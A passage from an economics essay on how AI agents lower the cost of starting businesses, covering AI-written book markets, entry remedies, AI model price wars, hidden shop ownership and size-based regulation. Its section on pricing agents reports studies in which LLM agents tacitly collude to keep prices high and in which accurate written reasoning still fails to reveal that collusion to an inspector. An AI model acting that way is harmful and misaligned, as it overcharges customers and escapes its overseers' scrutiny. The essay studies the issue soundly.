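| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25% AI text earned about half as much per title as books with none, but their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. A few did very well, and the top one earned $643,000. AI text is much rarer in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample than in Reimers and Waldfogel's, partly because it leaves out books that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million. That excludes many of the AI books that almost nobody reads.

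Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew about ninefold. Both multiples are inflated because the sample includes only books released since January 2023, so it starts from almost nothing. Comparing books over their first 90 days on sale is a better test. On that measure, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres between 2023 releases and 2025 releases, and books without AI text earned less in seven. The exception was the fantasy, supernatural and horror genre, which AI reached last and where books without AI text earned 35% more.

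Genres differ in many other ways, so the pattern does not prove that AI books took the money. A change in who writes without AI probably doesn't explain it, though, because if weaker authors are the ones who switch to AI, those who remain should have earned more on average. Authors without AI also lost more in genres where more books are in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, which resembles the fixed pool of profit.

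Reimers and Waldfogel found no such damage. The number and popularity of books without AI stayed stable across Amazon as a whole, and authors who were active before 2023 released more. Both findings can be true, because a novel can keep as many readers and earn less if its price falls, and genre fiction may be more crowded than the average category. Lower earnings for human authors are not by themselves a loss to society, since the money goes to other authors or stays with readers, but society would lose if good writers gave up.

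The evidence of displacement is stronger for images. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large online image marketplace and concluded that generative AI crowded out images made without it. They also found that the images people bought improved in quality and variety, so buyers benefited even though many sellers lost out.

In music, little of the flood may reach listeners. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving about 50,000 entirely AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of all uploads, but that they accounted for only about 0.5% of plays. It judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent, typically software streaming tracks to collect royalties.

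### Scams are a different problem

A dull novel and a music track that only bots play both add clutter, but they need different treatment. A few people may want the novel, so the excess-entry argument applies. The bot owner takes money from the royalty pool and provides nothing in return. Fake shops, copied apps and invented reviews are also fraud, and they make Akerlof's problem worse by lowering the average quality that buyers expect.

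Platforms' own figures show that many attempts to enter their markets were dishonest even before agents made entry easier. Apple said it rejected more than 1.9 million of about 7.7 million app submissions in 2024, including updates to existing apps. About 320,000 of the rejected submissions were copies, spam or otherwise misleading. Most of the rest had faults that honest developers also make, such as bugs or poor handling of private data. Amazon counted six million attempts by bad actors to open seller accounts in 2020 and about 700,000 in 2023, and partly credited its identity checks for the drop. Both companies have an interest in looking vigilant, and their figures leave out any fakes they failed to detect.

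Some cases fall in between. None of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample included a statement on whether AI had written any of the text. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company but does not tell customers. Readers who would pay less for a book with AI-generated text have no easy way to avoid one.

### Which remedies spare honest newcomers

A platform can reduce a flood by making entry more expensive again, but that also restores the barrier that kept the school cook out. The table uses invented amounts to compare how six remedies would affect an honest newcomer with one product and a producer with 1,000.

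| Remedy | Newcomer with one product | Producer with 1,000 products | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of $100 per product | Pays $100 | Pays $100,000 | Also stops good ideas with small markets |
| Refundable deposit of $100 per product | Gets it back after a few months | Has $100,000 tied up and may lose it | Does little about honest but poor products |
| Cap of two products a month | Notices nothing | Needs about 42 years | Fails if one person can use many names |
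| Identity check | Loses some time and privacy | Passes once | Doesn't limit volume alone |
| Ranking by track record | Stays hidden until customers arrive | One hit can promote the rest | Favours established sellers |
| Buyers' own agents | May be noticed without any reviews | Must win over each agent | Sellers can trick agents and platforms can block them |

The classic remedy for excess entry is a fee, such as the licence fee Mankiw and Whinston mention. In the market with $1 million of profit and a $500 entry cost, a fee of $49,500 would bring the number of firms back to 20. They would spend only $10,000 on entering, and the other $990,000 would go to whoever collects the fee instead of being spent on duplicated work. But the fortieth habit tracker would pay the same fee as the only allergy planner. It also matters whether a platform charges per developer or per app. Apple charges most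 developers $99 a year however many apps they publish, so a developer with 99 apps pays $1 a year for each.

Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore the cost of sending a signal, for example by charging people to post on social media. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents for each page they collect. The charges can be tiny. At ten cents per job application, someone who applies for 30 jobs would pay $3, while someone who uses a program to apply for 100,000 would pay $10,000.

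Deposits separate honest sellers from dishonest ones better than fees do. An honest founder who deposits $500 with a marketplace for six months, and could have earned 8% a year on that money, gives up $20 in interest. A fake shop loses the whole $500 once buyers complain, as long as the marketplace judges complaints fairly and rivals can't invent them.

Caps on new products do little harm to newcomers, who rarely have many products, but platforms tend to set them too high to matter. Since 2023, Amazon has limited authors to three new titles a day, which allows nearly 1,100 a year. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention one author who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, and even that output is far below Amazon's limit.

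Even a strict cap on submissions per person may not reduce the total. arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month from October 1, 2026, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363. In October they rose again, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. A cap stops only people who would have exceeded it, so it has little effect if most of the growth comes from people who each send one paper. One month of data isn't enough to tell what would have happened without the cap, and the cap may still have spared moderators some of the weakest papers.

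Caps also depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same person, because someone with 50 accounts has 50 allowances. Shahidi and colleagues describe two ways to check. A platform can require everyone to log in and ban those who misbehave, but a banned person can open another account. Alternatively, a separate system can certify that each account belongs to a different person, as the World Foundation does by scanning people's irises. Such a system could stop one person from posing as thousands without revealing who anyone is, but it works only if most people join. It also wouldn't stop a verified person from publishing 1,000 bad apps unless the platform combined it with a cap.

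In 2017, Apple stopped accepting apps made with commercial templates. The rule hurt small businesses that had paid for a simple app in good faith, and Apple loosened it within months. A similar ban on AI-written apps would exclude far more honest founders, and Apple would have trouble enforcing it.

Ranking by track record protects buyers with little burden on them, but it can create a new barrier to entry. Suppose a marketplace hides products with fewer than ten reviews, and one customer in 50 writes a review. A newcomer needs 500 customers to become visible, which costs $15,000 if each takes $30 of advertising. In the $1 million market, entry then costs $15,500 instead of $500, and only 64 firms can survive. The marketplace could reduce this barrier by showing each new product to a few hundred randomly chosen shoppers and using their reactions to decide whether to show it more widely. Shoppers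 would see more bad products, but the burden on each would be small.

Rankings do not always shut newcomers out. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, books with substantial AI text rose to 31% of the titles newly entering each genre's top 25, though that ranking covers only the sampled books. On Product Hunt, however, solo makers lost ground in the daily top ten as launches multiplied.

Agents that work for buyers could make it practical to compare many more products. A person can't realistically try 200 apps, but an agent could do so for a modest computing bill, as long as it can inspect them. It could test whether a booking app allows double bookings even if the app has no reviews, which would help a good newcomer more than any ranking does. For things it can't test, such as a restaurant's food, the agent would still rely on reviews, which other agents may have written. Sellers are already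 learning to write product pages that influence AI models.

Whether cheap entry helps customers depends heavily on who supplies the buyer's agent. Shahidi and colleagues compare a platform-supplied agent to rented bowling shoes. Such an agent is convenient and has detailed information about the platform, but it may steer buyers towards the products the platform prefers and ignore those sold elsewhere. An agent that the buyer brings along can compare sellers across sites, unless the platforms block it.

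## Who holds market power when anyone can enter?

The number of sellers is a poor guide to who has market power, the ability to keep prices above cost without losing most customers. That power can belong to a supplier or platform that customers hardly notice, or to one owner of many shops. For example, a company that supplies the AI agents buyers use can influence which shops make sales without running a shop itself. Ten thousand more shops would not weaken its position, and might strengthen it, because they would all need to reach the same buyers.

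### Where profit goes when software is cheap

Suppose a marketplace has 20 advertising places, each of which brings in 1,000 customers a year. Customers pay $100 a year for hairdressing software that costs $70 per customer to provide. Only 15 companies can build it, so five places stay empty and the marketplace can't charge much for the others. AI agents then cut the cost to $20, and 200 companies can build the software. Each place is now worth up to $80,000, and the companies bid close to that because there are only 20 places. The marketplace collects nearly $1.6 million, and the software companies keep little. Customers would get more of the saving if they compared prices, because companies could then win business by charging less than $100.

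When rivals can easily copy an invention, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to make and sell it, such as factories or a service network. David Teece described this pattern in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s, but American companies with stronger ties to hospitals overtook it, and EMI left the business within about eight years.

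The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI. AI helps start-ups enter many markets where companies use models, but model development is a different kind of market.

### The market for AI models

The Herfindahl index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

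Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses pay to connect their own software to AI models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,067. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, for an index of at least 2,770. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*).

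The ranking differs on other measures. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that among 162 companies that named their main platform for building agents, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Among customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, 44.8% paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share was 4.1% a month earlier, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The same few companies lead on every measure, but Google's fall from 21% to 9% in a year suggests that a large share is not secure.

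The leading labs have not yet turned their market shares into large profits. Anthropic's operating profit was about 8.4% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it has committed to buying large amounts of computing power for years, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半*. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI models, reported an operating profit of about 63% of revenue for the quarter ending in October 2025. The periods differ, but these figures suggest that computing power has been scarcer than the models.

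### Price competition between models

The strongest evidence against lasting power for the labs is how fast their prices fell in 2026. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) lists the changes from June. OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% five weeks after announcing the model. OpenAI's own chart showed that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro would have been better value without the cut. In July, Chang's *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (2026) had already linked OpenAI's planned price cuts to Claude's gains and to cheap Chinese models. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型”* (2026) gives the prices.

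Labs charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | Woolf |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | Woolf |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 凤凰网 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | 凤凰网 |
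| September 22 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 凤凰网 |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | 吕 |

The best model cost the same in September as in June, with Claude Fable 5.1 priced at $10 and $50, like Fable 5 before it. But Anthropic said Opus 5.5 could match Fable 5.1 on most tasks for 40% of the price. A lab can therefore charge a lot for being ahead, but only for a short time. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) estimates that the price of any given level of ability falls roughly tenfold a year, and argues that labs can still profit if they keep releasing something better. Ramp's figures fit this so far, since the leading model families took 69.5% of its customers' model spending in October, up from 67.7% in September.

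Open-weight models add to the pressure. Anyone can download and run them, and the best ones are some months behind the leaders. 岳 reports that they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. They account for 19% of US business usage but only 4% of spending. Chinese companies receive 89% of that open-weight spending, and one model, Kimi, accounts for 61%. The Herfindahl index for open-weight spending is over 4,100, about the same as for the whole market. But this share gives Kimi's maker much less power, because other companies can host the same model and charge less.

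降噪NoNoise (2026), in *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了*, expects the price war to end with fewer labs, since thin margins favour companies with a lot of capital, and argues that businesses find it expensive to change models once they have built their work around one. But Ramp's data suggest that business customers switch easily as models, prices and data rules change, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Both may be right, because changing the model behind a chat window takes minutes, while a company that has tested hundreds of instructions on one model has to test them all again if it switches.

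When AI models get cheaper, small companies gain less than they save on their own bills, because their rivals pay the same prices. In the earlier budget for an app with 300 customers, an 80% price cut would reduce the monthly AI bill from $600 to $120. Competing apps would save as much, and might use the savings to lower their prices or advertise more.

A solo founder also has little influence over terms. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict about discounts once business customers have used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI is more flexible. Customers can use one lab's offer to bargain with the other, but a lab has more reason to bargain with a bank than with someone who spends $600 a month.

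### When a supplier cuts off, copies or reprices

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Cursor lost its supplier because of who owned it, not because of how it had used the models. But according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Cut Cursor's Access Over Just 5% of Its Usage* (2026), Cursor said OpenAI handled only 5% of its traffic, so the loss was small.

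Windsurf, another coding tool, was less prepared. Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. A founder who relies on one model supplier could have to rebuild the product in a week.

Customers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. AI Founders' *Anthropic Cut Off European Users Overnight* (2026), a short item on a Czech website for start-ups, reports that Anthropic withdrew access from European users, including paying businesses, without notice or a way to appeal. It gives neither a date nor a cause, so it is weak evidence. Customers who download an open-weight model avoid this risk, though its maker may not release the next version openly.

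A supplier can also become a competitor. Many independent coding companies rent their models from labs that also sell their own coding agents. Menlo Ventures estimates that yearly spending on the labs' agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. The independent companies' share of the market therefore fell from about 77% to 29%.

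Retail is an older and better-measured case. Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu found in *Competing with Complementors* (2018) that within ten months Amazon itself began selling about 3% of the products in their sample. It tended to choose popular ones, and the sellers it competed with then offered fewer products on the site. Customers gained from cheaper delivery. The conflict is the same as in the market for cheap apps, except that the imitator also runs the marketplace and can see what sells.

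A platform can quickly close a business that depends on it by raising prices. In 2023 the discussion site Reddit began charging apps $12,000 for every 50 million requests for its data. Apollo, one developer's popular app for reading Reddit, made about seven billion requests a month. Its bill would have been about $20 million a year, so the developer shut it down.

These are all cases of hold-up, although in some the partner also had a legitimate reason, since a lab may not want to supply a rival. Founders can protect themselves against a lab by using two or more models, but they have no substitute for Reddit.

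### Platforms, data, reputation and licences

App stores charge for access to customers. Apple's standard commission in 2025 was 30%, or 15% for developers earning under $1 million a year. For the app with 300 customers, 15% would be $450 a month. Apple handles the card payments, which saves $180, so the owner's monthly profit would fall from $900 to $630. In April 2025 a US judge barred Apple from taking a commission when an app sends buyers to a website to pay. That December an appeals court upheld most of the decision, but said Apple should be able to charge something.

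Advertising was the largest cost in that budget, at $900 a month. According to the marketing research company WARC, Amazon, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, took more than half of all advertising money spent outside China in 2025. They sell much of their advertising space by auction, so founders who save money on software can pay part of the savings to these companies, as in the example of the 20 advertising places.

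Payment companies are another kind of gatekeeper. Stripe said in its 2025 annual letter that it served more than five million businesses, directly or through other platforms, and that founders created 25% of new Delaware corporations through Atlas, its incorporation service. Rivals offer similar services for similar fees, so Stripe's size gives it limited power over prices, but its decision to close an account still matters a great deal to the founder.

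AI assistants may become another place where customers find companies. Stripe and OpenAI have developed a standard for buying through assistants, which Stripe calls open by design. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the terms of access to models determine which companies can supply agents. They think that if agent providers have to own a model to succeed, the market for agents will become as concentrated as the market for models.

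The kind of data that protects Tesla from General Motors also matters in other markets. A new lender with a better model still lacks an older lender's ten years of repayment records. *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a survey of US executives, found that most companies that use AI rent it from providers instead of building up such assets themselves.

Reputation is scarce too, and it is more valuable when customers face many similar offers. In a controlled experiment on eBay, Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) sold matched vintage postcards under an established seller's name and under new names. Buyers paid the established seller about 8% more, a premium that can equal a shop's whole profit margin.

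Licences can be the most valuable input. Medvi depends on partners with access to doctors and pharmacies. In New York, a permit to run a yellow taxi cost more than $1 million in 2014, although the car and the driver were easy to find. Once Uber and similar services could carry passengers without one, the price fell below $200,000 within a few years. If AI agents or new laws made a licence less necessary, its holders could lose their profits just as quickly.

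### A thousand shops with one owner

A person can also gain market power by secretly owning many of the sellers. If 1,000 online shops each have 0.1% of a market, the Herfindahl index is 1,000 × 0.1², or 10, which is almost as low as it can be. If one person secretly owns 400 of the shops, that person has 40% of the market, and the true index is 40² for the owner plus 600 × 0.1² for everyone else, or 1,606.

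| Shops with the same owner | Owner's share | Index by registered company | True index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 109 |
| 200 | 20% | 10 | 408 |
| 400 | 40% | 10 | 1,606 |
| 424 | 42.4% | 10 | 1,804 |

The owner can earn more by raising prices than 400 separate owners could. Suppose a shop has 100 customers and makes $10 on each. If it raises its price by $1, it loses 12 customers and makes $968 instead of $1,000, so an independent owner would not raise the price. But if the customers who leave spread out evenly over the market, about five of them go to the same owner's other shops. The owner makes about $48 on them, which brings the total to $1,016, so the increase is profitable.

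AI agents make it cheaper for one owner to run many shops that look independent. One person could run 400, each with its own name, design and customer service. A concentration index may still overstate the power of an owner with a 40% share, because if starting a shop costs almost nothing, higher prices attract new rivals and the share shrinks. The strategy works better where customers' attention is scarce, since an owner whose shops fill eight of the 20 places on a search page can keep newcomers off the page.

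Competition authorities would have trouble noticing that one person controlled 400 shops. An official who calculated the index from registered companies would get 10 and see no reason to investigate. US companies generally have to report a purchase before completing it only if it is worth more than about $134 million, and someone who starts 400 shops has no purchase to report. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) shows that after Congress raised the reporting threshold in 2001, purchases of competitors increased among the deals that companies no longer had to report.

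An antitrust authority that found the owner might still have no case. US law against price-fixing applies to separate businesses, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other. The law against monopolies usually requires a market share well above 40%. Hiding the ownership from customers could break consumer protection rules, but charging the same price might not be illegal.

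Authorities sometimes act against a series of small purchases. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, which had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas over about a decade, and alleged that it used its size to raise prices. But that case involved real clinics with known buyers. To find one owner behind 400 websites, an authority would need ownership records, or would have to notice that the shops' prices moved together and their payments ended up in the same account.

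### Which companies use AI and grow

Large companies are more likely than small ones to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it in spring 2026, compared with under 20% of firms with four employees or fewer. Use had risen since December among firms with 20 or more employees, but not significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* reports that the gap remained in August.

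Many researchers had hoped that AI would help small firms catch up with large ones. The Census Bureau article *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) cites the argument that generative AI could do this by letting small firms' staff do tasks that once required a specialist.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 117,000 firms in the winter of 2025–26. Only 18% used AI in any part of the business, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Half or more of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used it. AI use follows a J-shaped pattern by firm size, so it doesn't rise steadily from the smallest firms to the largest.

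The economist John Haltiwanger, who worked on the study, explains in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) why other surveys give much higher figures. An Atlanta Fed survey put the share near 80%, but it gave more weight to firms with more employees. About 90% of US firms have fewer than 20 employees, and together they employ about 20% of workers.

The Census survey includes only firms with employees, so it misses the solo founders who rely on AI most. About one firm in ten responded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so earlier figures are not comparable with later ones.

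AI spending is even more uneven than AI use. Kharazian reports that the median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median among the top 1% was $10,200. Most of these top spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical companies, so they aren't necessarily large. Companies that use AI intensively may gain a growing advantage over others, whatever their size.

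Evidence that AI makes large firms grow faster comes mostly from before ChatGPT. Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, used CVs and job advertisements to identify US companies that hired people with AI skills in the 2010s. Companies that increased such staff by one standard deviation more had about 20% more sales growth over eight years. The growth came more from new products than from cutting costs. Most of the gains went to companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

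Small firms can now rent AI without hiring specialists, so the pattern may not repeat. Bonney and colleagues find that firms using AI in more parts of the business perform better, but successful firms may have more money to try it. Gusto's *The Reality of AI’s Impact on Small Businesses* follows about 7,700 small companies that use its payroll software. When the share of work exposed to AI rose by ten percentage points, monthly revenue was about 2.2% higher six months later. Gusto bases exposure on the kind of work people do, so a company that hires a marketer could count as more exposed without using AI.

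In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), over 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity in the previous three years. Large firms are ahead in using AI, but nobody has yet shown that generative AI is making them larger at small firms' expense.

### Pricing agents that don't undercut each other

Many small sellers could still charge high prices if their AI agents learned not to compete, which economists call collusion. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which sellers communicate privately, from tacit collusion, in which each only watches the others' public prices. Tacit collusion alone is legal in most countries.

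A standard model shows when it can last. Suppose N identical sellers all charge the monopoly price and share the profit equally. One that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one round, and after that a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a dollar of profit in the next round is worth δ (delta) dollars today, keeping the high price is worthwhile when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

For tacit collusion to last, δ, the value of next period's profit relative to this period's, has to be at least 0.5 with two sellers, 0.9 with ten and 0.999 with 1,000. Cheap entry therefore makes collusion harder by adding sellers, but fast agents make it easier. A rival that checks prices every minute can respond to a price cut within a minute, and profit a minute from now is worth almost as much as profit now.

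In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can settle on high prices without communicating with each other. One explanation, from Abada and Lambin, is that the programs stop trying lower prices too early. There is also some evidence from real markets. German petrol stations gained access to pricing software in 2017, and Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

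Sara Fish and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4 and found that small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents charged more when told not to do anything that would undermine profits than when reminded that lower prices usually bring more sales. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found the same difference with DeepSeek-V3.1, although prices were further from the monopoly level.

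Garra also tested three remedies. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Reducing the agent's profit by the damages a court might award brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random worked best. That is encouraging for markets that are cheap to enter, but a real entrant would want a profit and might learn to follow the others' prices.

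*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that two copies of the same agent keep prices high when they give weight to future profits. GPT-5-mini raised prices by 57% and DeepSeek-R1 by 22%. Differences between the agents generally weakened the effect, but when they ran on models of different sizes, the agent on the larger model sometimes set a high price and the other followed. Agents can also be unreliable partners. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, undercut its own minimum price in the vending machine contest.

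Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The model whose written reasoning best matched how it set prices still charged more than the competitive price. An inspector could therefore read an accurate explanation of a price and find no sign of a plan to collude.

None of these experiments resembles a market with 1,000 shops. But if most of the shops rent their agents from two labs, they may behave more like a few sellers than like 1,000. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a company could sell agents that are attractive because they keep prices high when they interact.

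The law on shared pricing software is still unsettled. In August 2025, a US appeals court ruled that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip did not break competition law merely by licensing the same pricing software. That November, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed to a settlement with the US Justice Department that limits its use of competing landlords' private data.

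## Can regulators keep up with many small companies?

Much business law exempts small firms from costly duties on the assumption that they do little harm. Enforcement also relies on the assumption that firms are few and expensive to replace, so a modest number of inspections will keep most owners honest. Agent-run companies weaken both assumptions, because a company can now have very large sales with almost no staff, and an owner who gets into trouble can set up another one within days.

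### Rules that start at a headcount

Many laws use the number of employees to decide which companies they cover.

| Rule | Starts at | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law on race, sex, religious and disability discrimination | 15 employees | Treat staff and applicants fairly |
| US federal law on age discrimination | 20 employees | The same, for people aged 40 or over |
| US family and medical leave | 50 employees | Up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave |
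| US mass-layoff notice | 100 full-time employees | 60 days' warning |
| EU data-protection records | 250 employees, with wide exceptions | A written record of how the company uses personal data |

These rules don't count AI agents, and they generally leave out independent contractors, so a company with two employees could hire 300 freelancers and owe none of them family leave.

Headcount is a reasonable measure for rules that protect employees, since a company without employees has no one for those rules to protect. But when a company replaces some of its staff with agents, the remaining employees can lose protection. If an insurance agency goes from 60 employees to 12, those 12 lose their federal right to family leave and most of their federal protection against discrimination, although many states' laws cover smaller employers.

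Headcount is a much worse basis for exempting companies from rules that protect customers, because an app with no employees can hold the medical histories of three million people. The EU's current exemption from record-keeping also depends on the data an organisation handles. According to PPC Land's *GDPR relaxes record-keeping for companies under 750 employees*, an organisation with fewer than 250 employees is exempt only if it handles personal data occasionally and holds no sensitive kinds, such as health data. An online shop handles customer data every day, so it must keep records even if one person runs it.

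In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to raise the limit to 1,000 employees, except where the use of data is high-risk, as Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports. The Council, which represents national governments, still has to adopt the change, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR* describes a version with a limit of 750 employees, in which high risk was the only exception. If the Council adopts the change, an ordinary agent-run shop would no longer need to keep the record, but the medical app probably still would.

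The same package creates a category of "small mid-cap" companies, which will get some of the relief now reserved for smaller firms. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026), a small mid-cap has fewer than 1,000 employees and either turnover of up to €200 million or assets of up to €172 million. A two-person company with sales of €1.5 billion would therefore qualify if its assets were below €172 million, which is quite possible if suppliers hold the inventory and the owners take out the profits.

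The UK has a similar gap. A private company there is usually exempt from an audit if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of at most £15 million, assets of at most £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees. A company with few assets and no employees meets the last two, so it is usually exempt whatever its sales.

### What French firms did at 50 employees

France shows how companies respond to a headcount threshold. At 50 employees, a firm has to set up a works council, a profit-sharing plan and much else. In tax returns, far more firms report 49 employees than 50.

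Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate what the rules cost. In France the number of firms drops at 50 employees and stays below the expected line for all larger sizes, whereas in most countries it falls smoothly as size increases. They calculated that a 2.3% tax on labour would produce the same drop, and put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mostly because of unemployment, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The 2.3% figure depends on an assumption about how quickly firms become less efficient as they grow, and other plausible assumptions give 0.7% to 5.9%. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, model the same rules as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax afterwards.

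Many French firms that declared 49 employees actually had more. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from its payroll records, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their staff rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. The number on the tax form doesn't affect a firm's tax, so nobody had much reason to check it. But unions and employees could see it, and the share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passed 49.

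Askenazy and colleagues conclude that studies may misjudge the cost of the rules if they assume firms fully comply. Garicano and colleagues had already repeated their estimate with payroll data and got similar results, because the estimate depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms, not on the spike just below the threshold. Both accounts suggest that firms will avoid a threshold if they can do so cheaply.

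AI agents offer firms a legal way to stay below 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the 50th employee brings extra costs of about 21% of an average year's wage, or roughly €6,700, and that each further employee adds about €730 a year. A firm that used an AI agent instead of hiring a 50th employee could avoid the €6,700 without misreporting anything.

### Thresholds based on sales, users or risk

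Lawmakers could decide which companies a law covers by measuring something closer to the harm a company can do. California's privacy law covers businesses with more than about $26.6 million in yearly revenue, but it also covers smaller ones that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An agent-run company could meet any of these thresholds without hiring anyone.

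Each measure has weaknesses. A revenue limit would not cover a free app that leaks its users' data, and user counts are hard to check when many accounts belong to bots. Firms also stay below revenue limits. British businesses, for example, bunch just under the sales threshold for value-added tax registration, now £90,000. An owner could also split one business into ten. UK tax officials can treat artificially separated businesses as one, but only after discovering that the same person controls them.

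Staying small or splitting up helps a company avoid rules based on size more than rules based on risk. For example, selling even one bottle of unsafe medicine is illegal. But founders have to judge for themselves whether their work is risky, and a solo founder may have no lawyer to ask. A short list of risky activities, such as handling health records or lending money, would be easier to follow than a general test, but it would miss new dangers until someone updated it.

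Replacing employees with agents can also reduce payroll tax revenue. Suppose a US call centre pays 40 people $60,000 each. Social Security and Medicare taxes on those wages, including both the employer's and the workers' shares, come to about $367,000 a year. If agents do the work for $400,000, the government loses that revenue unless the 40 people find similar jobs. The company's profit rises by almost $2.2 million, and a 21% corporate tax on the increase would raise about $459,000. But if competitors make the same change and prices fall, most of the extra profit goes to customers, and the government collects much less corporate tax.

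Employers also make taxes easier to collect, because they withhold tax from wages and report what they pay. The US tax authority estimates that people misreport about 1% of wage income, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. More solo businesses would mean more unreported income of this kind, unless payment companies report it. In 2025 Congress limited such reporting by restoring a rule under which marketplaces and payment apps report only sellers with more than $20,000 in sales and 200 transactions a year.

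### The arithmetic of deterrence

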